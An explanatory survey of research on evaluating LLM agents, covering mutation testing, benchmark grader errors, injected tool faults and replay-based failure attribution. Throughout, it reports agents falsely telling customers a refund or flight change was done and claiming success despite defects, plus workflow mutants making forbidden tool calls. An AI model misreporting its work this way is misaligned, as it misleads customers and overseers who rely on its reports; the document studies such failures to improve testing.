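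Larger models have a similar weakness. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani studied 1,730 failed runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 36 per cent of them, the agent falsely told the customer that it had done something, such as paying a refund. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell these false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The score is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Confident wording made the judges more likely to accept a run, whether or not the agent had done the work.

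The test may have been unusually hard, because Advani selected the false successes, but not the real successes, by their confident wording. In a second experiment, on the AppWorld benchmark, the best score was 0.54, but this is weak evidence about the judges because the experiment compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. A judge that correctly called both kinds of run incomplete would also have scored about 0.5.

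Newer agents still falsely claim success. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five agents on 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Claude Opus 5 claimed success despite a concrete defect in 15 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 38.

A state check catches a false claim about a refund if the refund is missing from the database. If the agent issues the refund correctly but then invents a promise that a courier will collect the item, the check misses the promise. A separate judge that looks for evidence of each claim in the reply might catch it, but Mohammadi did not test one.

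Model judges can pass failed runs and also reject successful ones. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested two judges on 62 τ-bench runs, of which 10 had succeeded. G-Eval, a widely used judging method, passed 11 runs, 9 of which had failed. A new method passed 8 runs, 6 of which had failed. Each method rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs.

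### Seeding defects to test the tests

Mohammadi measured a judge by inserting faults into finished runs. Mutation testing measures a test suite by inserting defects into the system itself, whereas a fuzzer mutates the system's inputs. Each altered copy of the system is a mutant, and a suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test shows a difference from the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

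Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to systems in which several language model agents pass requests to one another. In one system, a triage agent sends airline customers either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seat bookings. A mutation might remove one of these handovers, make a tool return errors, delete an agent's instructions, or allow the question-answering agent to change bookings. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini for the agents and applied 14 kinds of mutation across ten workflows. It covered 1,084 mutants and took 29,601 runs.

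They used three criteria for a kill:

- **Structure:** the agents use different tools, make different handovers or trigger different access restrictions.
- **Outcome:** the steps happen in a different sequence, or the agent now refuses a task that it used to complete (or the reverse).
- **Safety:** an agent successfully makes a tool call that the original workflow forbids.

The table shows the mutation scores of three suites that imitate common testing practice.

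| Test suite | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick tests, covering agents within two handovers of the start | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| End-to-end tests, one or two per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of all possible tests | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

A fourth suite, which tests every agent, permission, restriction and handover, scored 100 per cent on all three criteria. This score was guaranteed, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that at least one of the suite's tests could kill.

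All three ordinary suites did worst on safety. A workflow with a missing permission soon fails at some task, but one with an extra permission still does everything it did before. A test can find the extra permission only by including a request that an agent should refuse.

Across the three suites, removing a restriction was the hardest kind of change to detect, with scores between 19 and 28 per cent on the outcome criterion. These low scores are less worrying than they seem because an agent in this experiment also needs explicit permission to use a tool, so removing the restriction did not make the tool available. The safety column is better evidence because it covers only mutants that led to forbidden calls.

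These scores measure whether the tests trigger a defect, not whether the suite's own oracle would notice it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared the full record of each run with that of the original workflow. A real end-to-end test often checks only the final answer, so it would probably miss some of the mutants that count as killed here.

Chance can also inflate the scores. A test kills a mutant if at least two of three runs differ from the original's usual behaviour. If an agent with no defect departs from its usual sequence in 30 per cent of runs, the test will still record a kill about 22 per cent of the time. Testing the unchanged workflow as if it were a mutant would show how many kills are due to chance, much as the correct originals do in Mohammadi's study.

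### Errors in benchmark graders

When real failures are rare, even a low rate of wrong rejections can make most reported failures false, as with the crash monitor for the walking robot. A fuzzer could make this worse, because it keeps inputs that seem to cause failures and may end up searching for mistakes in the grader.

Benchmarks for agents that operate web browsers and desktop software often wrongly record failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five such benchmarks had recorded as failures, and found that 15.3 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7 per cent of the runs the agent had done the task, and in 4.7 per cent the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. About 22 per cent of the verdicts were wrong on WebArena and AssistantBench, while WorkArena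 had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs.

Dong and colleagues did not review any passes, so they could not find graders that are too lenient. Xiao and Cai found such a grader in WorkArena++, a related benchmark (*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, 2026). One of its tasks requires a gap of at most an hour between scheduled requests, but the grader accepts gaps of up to 24 hours. In another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budget covers it. The grader gave full credit to replies that had the right cost but the wrong answer about the budget.

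Xiao and Cai also found that the grader for a tax benchmark in LegalBench deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejects the answer. Correcting the grader raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

The tests in coding benchmarks can reject correct solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix faults in real software, and automated tests check the results. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, the tests rejected correct solutions. As agents improve, a growing share of their remaining failures will come from tasks like these.

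In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in the same benchmark. Their stricter tests rejected 19.8 per cent of the solutions that had previously passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. The two findings are compatible, because a test can require an irrelevant detail and fail to check an important one. Stricter tests can also introduce errors. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove added tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests depended on how the reference solution happened to behave.

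OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a separate check by Datacurve, in which SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24 per cent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 per cent of the time. These two figures are weaker evidence because Datacurve makes a competing benchmark and used a language model to decide which solutions were correct.

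Rerunning a grader on saved output is a simple way to find some of these errors. When Sediqin and colleagues did this for Agents' Last Exam, between 2 and 9 of each agent's 15 to 24 recorded passes turned into failures, and one or two failures turned into passes. They also checked whether the agent had computed its answer, reported its result honestly and got a similar score in repeated runs. Only 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions, compared with 76 of 180 on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench. The remaining passes were not necessarily grading errors, since the most common problem on Terminal-Bench was that the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

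Model graders can be inconsistent. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one in six verdicts changed when the same model graded the same work twice.

A tester can also compare several agents. If they all fail a task in the same way, *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) recommends suspecting the task or its grader first. In one such case, the agents were right and the grader's code contained a mistake. But agents can share a weakness, so someone still has to inspect the task before dismissing the failure.

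## How can a test tell whether the agent could have avoided the failure?

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The booking tool returns "success" without changing the reservation, and the agent tells the customer that the change went through. A state check correctly records a failure. Whether the agent could have avoided it depends on what it had seen, and what it could have looked up, before it replied.

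*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agent could have avoided the failure. It takes customer-service tasks from τ-bench, makes a tool return a false result, and records whether the agent received evidence against that result before first using it.

### Counterevidence, arrival and first use

The study uses four kinds of false result. A tool may report an update it never made, show a return flight dated before the outbound flight, give the wrong payment type, or list the wrong option for an item in an order.

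An observation is valid counterevidence if it meets five conditions:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the false result.
- It concerns the same booking or item.
- It concerns the same state or request. A reservation that the agent read before attempting a change, for example, does not show whether the change worked.
- The testers did not alter it to agree with the false result.
- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the false result.

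The arrival time is the step by which all the necessary counterevidence has entered the agent's context. The first use is the first message or tool call that comes after the false result and whose content depends on the fact in question. Looking the fact up does not count as a use. The agent adopts the false result if it treats that result as true in at least one use.

Here are two possible runs of the flight example:

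| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests the change, and the tool returns "success" | Requests the change, and the tool returns "success" |
| 2 | Tells the customer that the flight has changed | Reads the reservation, which still shows the old flight |
| 3 | Reads the reservation, which still shows the old flight | Tells the customer that the flight has changed |

The agent makes the same false statement in both runs. In run A, it first uses the statement at step 2 and sees the counterevidence at step 3. In run B, the order is reversed, so the agent had already seen that the statement was false when it first used it.

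### The admission rule

He and colleagues use a test only if the agent had a way to discover the error in time. They must find a legal continuation of the run, called a witness, that satisfies

arrival time < first use < ∞

The second inequality means that the agent later uses the fact. The witness starts from the same conversation and false result. It may use only the agent's tools and permissions, and only identifiers that the agent could have obtained. For a flight change that the tool never saved, one extra call to read the reservation is enough. The researchers screened candidates until they had 30 tests of each kind. They left a case undecided when they found no witness, since failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

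A planning oracle works in a similar way when it confirms a bug by finding a better plan. The witness also avoids hindsight, because it uses only information the agent could have obtained. But it proves less than a better plan does, because it does not have to complete the task. If the booking tool fails to save the change no matter how often the agent tries, no policy can get the customer onto the new flight. The agent can still tell the customer the truth, so the failure is avoidable if the tester measures that instead of the final booking.

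Measuring only false statements also has a weakness, because an agent can avoid adopting any false result by handing every request to a human.

### What the agents did

The study covers five language models and 1,191 faulted runs. A model took a faulted test only after it had solved the same task with the tools working normally. The main analysis uses one run per model and test. In 141 of these runs, the tool reported an update that it did not make, called a suppressed update. The agent adopted the false result in 101 of them. The table shows when evidence against the false result arrived.

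| Model | Before first use | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the false result | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false result in all 84 runs without timely evidence and in 17 of the 57 runs where the evidence came first. At least 13 of those 17 runs came from DeepSeek Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna always got the evidence in time and adopted the false result only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never got the evidence, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually got it, but only after it had used the result. Both adopted the false result every time, so a developer who saw only their adoption rates could not tell them apart.

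These habits depend partly on the interface. He and colleagues ran matched tests on four of the models with and without a cue to reread the reservation. Removing the cue reduced the number of runs that reread it from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that got the evidence before first use from 54 to 0. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. They caution that this does not isolate the arrival of evidence as the cause, since removing the cue may have changed the agents' behaviour in other ways.

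An agent may not notice evidence it already has. For two of the other faults, the tool response that gave the false result also contained the evidence against it. The agents adopted an impossible return date, earlier than the outbound flight, in all 149 runs, and the wrong payment type in 89 of 150.

In 26 of the 27 suppressed-update runs where the evidence arrived after the agent had first used the false result, the agent no longer endorsed that result at the end. When the evidence arrived earlier, the agent still endorsed the false result at the end in 14 of 17 runs. Rejecting the result later does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a customer to the airport for the wrong flight.

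### Ignored evidence, missed checks and undetectable errors

In the 17 runs with timely evidence, the agent ignored that evidence. These failures are bugs under the value-gap definition, because a policy with the same observations could have told the customer that the change had not gone through.

In the other 84 runs, the agent skipped a check that the admission rule guarantees it could have made in time. As with the pedestrian behind the parked van, whether this is a bug depends on how the tester accounts for chance. A policy that catches this error has to reread the record after every update, including the ones that worked. Suppose one update in 500 silently fails and each check costs one cent. Checking then pays on average only if a false confirmation costs more than $5. If the tester judges by the worst case instead, skipping the check is a bug however rare the error is. A benchmark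 that injects a fault into every run does not measure how often real tools fail in this way, so it cannot settle whether checking pays on average.

If the agent had no way to know, the failure is not a bug in the policy, provided that the tester compares the policy only with others that receive the same observations. The admission rule excludes such cases, but He and colleagues came close to creating them in a separate experiment by changing the authoritative record to agree with the false result. The agents then adopted the false result in all 56 suppressed-update runs and all 25 runs with a wrong item option, up from 47 and 22. An oracle that counted every adoption would record 81 agent failures for errors that the agent could not have detected from the record. The tool is defective in these runs, and retraining the agent would not help.

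The three cases need different fixes. An agent that ignores evidence needs to reason better about what it reads, while one that skips checks may only need an instruction to reread the record after each update.

Ordinary failures also include cases where the agent lacked something it needed. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled the main cause of 39 failed τ-bench runs by hand. In 13 runs the agent did not have complete information from the user, in two it had no tool for the request, and in one a system was down. Some of the 13 failures may still have been avoidable, since an agent can often ask the user for missing information. The study's automatic judge correctly identified none of the cases of missing information or a missing tool, even with a checklist of the categories.

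### Which step was decisive?

In a fault-injection test, the tester knows where the false information entered, but in an ordinary failed run, someone has to find the mistake first. Researchers call finding the mistake failure attribution.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied this question in systems where several language model agents work together. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest such mistake. Their definition also corrects the later actions, so it compares the run with the best possible continuation, not with what these agents would have done next. An early mistake from which the agents could easily have recovered may therefore count as decisive, like the speeding car's first, harmless decision to coast.

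Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures in this way, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automatic method for finding the agent identified the right one 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. These methods used models that are now old.

Barke and colleagues look instead for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one run from the earlier dataset, the label marked a problem that the system worked around by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-handling agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system made up a file path. This definition depends on what the agent did after the failure, and another policy might have recovered from the made-up path too.

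The AgentRx tool writes checks based on the tool descriptions, the company's rules and the run so far. One check recounts the T-shirt options in a tool's response and compares the total with the agent's answer. A language model then reads the list of violations and identifies the decisive step. Its choice matched the human label in about 43 per cent of τ-bench runs, compared with 30 per cent without the list. The match rate was 82.5 per cent on reports of cloud-service incidents, but half of those runs had three steps or fewer.

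Other tools give the judge different instructions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells it to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but did not. *SearchAuditor* (2026) tells it to pick the step that set the wrong course, even if the agent could have recovered later. If an agent makes a reasonable but wrong guess and later ignores evidence against it, the judge should select the step where the agent ignored the evidence under the first prompt, and the guess under the second. Only the first choice fits a definition of blame based on what the agent could have known.

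Many failures have no single step that ruined the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs. After each change the agent made to the database, they tested whether the task's reference actions could still produce the correct final state. Some change made this impossible in only 66 runs. In the other 530, the agent stopped while the task could still be completed.

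The agent's mistake in those 530 failures was stopping, and it could have avoided them as long as it could have learned the correct actions from the customer and the tools. Some of the 66 may also have been recoverable, if a different sequence of actions could have undone the damage.

This also explains why some attribution scores are misleadingly high. On the datasets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time without using the run's contents. On failures where replay can confirm the decisive step, the rule does little better than chance.

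Attribution is hard even when the judge is told what was false. He and colleagues tested several automatic methods on 120 faulted runs that human reviewers had labelled. They scored each method's detection of adoption by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of adoptions it found. A language model given only the run, the tool descriptions and the company's rules scored 0.64, and found the exact step where the agent first relied on the false result in 34 per cent of cases. Telling the model which fact was false and what would refute it raised these figures to 0.82 and 49 per cent. An adapted version of AgentRx reached 0.82 and 51 per cent.

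That version of AgentRx found at least 90 per cent of adoptions when the counterevidence appeared in the run, but only 9 per cent when it never appeared. When the agent never checks, the run contains no contradiction for a judge to notice. Such runs made up 57 of the 101 adoptions of a suppressed update, so a developer who relied on this judge would miss many failures that a simple check could have prevented. The judge also reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had not relied on the false result.

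### Blaming a capability

For a robot, knowing which capability failed may be more useful than knowing which step did. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanTest, a tool that fuzzes agents as they follow written directions through simulated homes. It checks four capabilities separately: perception, memory, planning and the choice of the next movement. When a run fails, CanTest replaces each faulty output in turn with the correct one and lets the run continue. If the robot then succeeds, that error helped to cause the failure. CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest such error. It prioritises mutating tests that exposed large errors.

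Replacing the output of the capability that CanTest blamed repaired between 81 and 97 per cent of the failures, depending on the capability and the agent. High figures are expected, because CanTest blames an error only if correcting it has already prevented the failure once. In a deterministic setting, repeating the same correction should work every time. Randomness in the agents may be one reason it sometimes didn't.

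The planning results are harder to interpret because CanTest takes its correct routes from an expert with a map of the whole home, which the agent lacks. If a failed run succeeds with the expert's route, the agent may only have been unlucky in its search, like the agents that took a long time to find a toilet. The check on the next movement avoids this problem because it compares the movement with the agent's own plan.

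### Replaying a run with one step changed

CanTest uses counterfactual replay. The tester restores the situation just before a suspect step, changes that step, and lets the same agent continue. If the agent and the environment are deterministic, one rerun shows whether the change would have prevented the failure.

Language model agents may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding from any point in a failed run. If a tester changes ten steps, one at a time, and reruns the agent from each one, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one rerun will succeed even if none of the changes matters, which would lead the tester to blame a harmless step.

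An agent may not repeat a failure when its task is rerun, even with the model's temperature set to zero, which should make its output as predictable as possible. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to study 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Rerunning the whole task produced the same failure 68 per cent of the time. Replaying the recorded model and tool outputs up to a chosen step, then running live from there, raised this to 81 per cent. Changing a suspicious step repaired 20 per cent of the failures in one attempt, while rerunning the task from the start repaired at most 7 per cent in three attempts, with or without feedback on what had gone wrong.

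A better approach is to measure how much replacing an action raises the chance of success. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a simulated back office to its exact earlier state, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then repeat this with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract the placebo's success rate. The placebo matters because even replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7 per cent of the time.

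Thirteen models were given 62 failures to diagnose, and the best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on average. In one of these failures, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The acceptance check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. The table shows four of the proposed corrections.

| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
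|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund 12.26 instead of 2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Attributing the failure to the earliest step whose correction rescues the run would pick step 34, although the mistake was in the email at step 43. Five continuations are also too few to be sure about a single step. If the first replacement made no difference, a split as uneven as three successes to none would occur by chance about one time in six. The corresponding probability for the corrected email is about one in twenty.

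Changing an early step also makes the agent redo every later step. Suppose an agent greets the customer at step 1 and makes a bad decision at step 5. Redoing the greeting also redoes the decision, so the greeting seems to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a redo still clearly changes the result.

This rule gives an incomplete answer when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent misreads the policy and then skips a check, and the two mistakes are independent, each with a 30 per cent chance. Starting again from the first step lowers the chance of failure from 100 to 9 per cent. Repeating only the second step lowers it to 30 per cent. Under the rule, only the skipped check counts as the cause, although avoiding either mistake would have prevented the failure.

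Shah also offers a method that divides the blame between the mistakes, based on the Shapley value from game theory. Each mistake's share is the average amount by which it raises the chance of failure with and without the other mistake. Misreading the policy raises the chance from 9 to 30 per cent if the agent decides afresh whether to do the check, and from 30 to 100 per cent if it has skipped the check. The average increase is 45.5 percentage points, and the skipped check gets the same share. Shah has tested both methods only on small artificial models with known causes.

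All of this assumes the tester can restore the earlier situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Continuations from the saved copies matched one another, but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools' failure rate was 5 per cent, and in 20 when it was 20 per cent. The copies lacked the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

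A replay can reach the same verdict as the original run without reproducing it exactly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. Only 42 replays passed every check on printed outputs, database changes and verdicts. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised that to 68. Most of the difference came from harmless text about when login tokens expire, but four replays matched the original run's outputs and verdict and still left different data in the database.

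Replay can confirm that an action caused a failure, despite random outputs, if it has an accurate restoration, a placebo and enough repetitions. If changing one action reliably raises the success rate, a policy that behaves like the agent except for that action does better from the same state, so the state is a bug. The replacement action must rely only on what the agent could have known at that step. In ReplayRCA, the diagnosing model reads the whole failed run first, so it may choose an action based on facts that the agent discovered later. More than half of the corrections that Canale and Soulis classified avoid much of this difficulty, because they make the agent read a document or record that it had skipped. These corrections raised the success rate by 41 points on average, so missed checks caused many of the failures.

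A failure may have been avoidable even if no single change would have prevented it. Of the 62 failures, 5 were ones that none of the 13 models could repair, but each model could change only one action, and avoiding some failures requires changing two.
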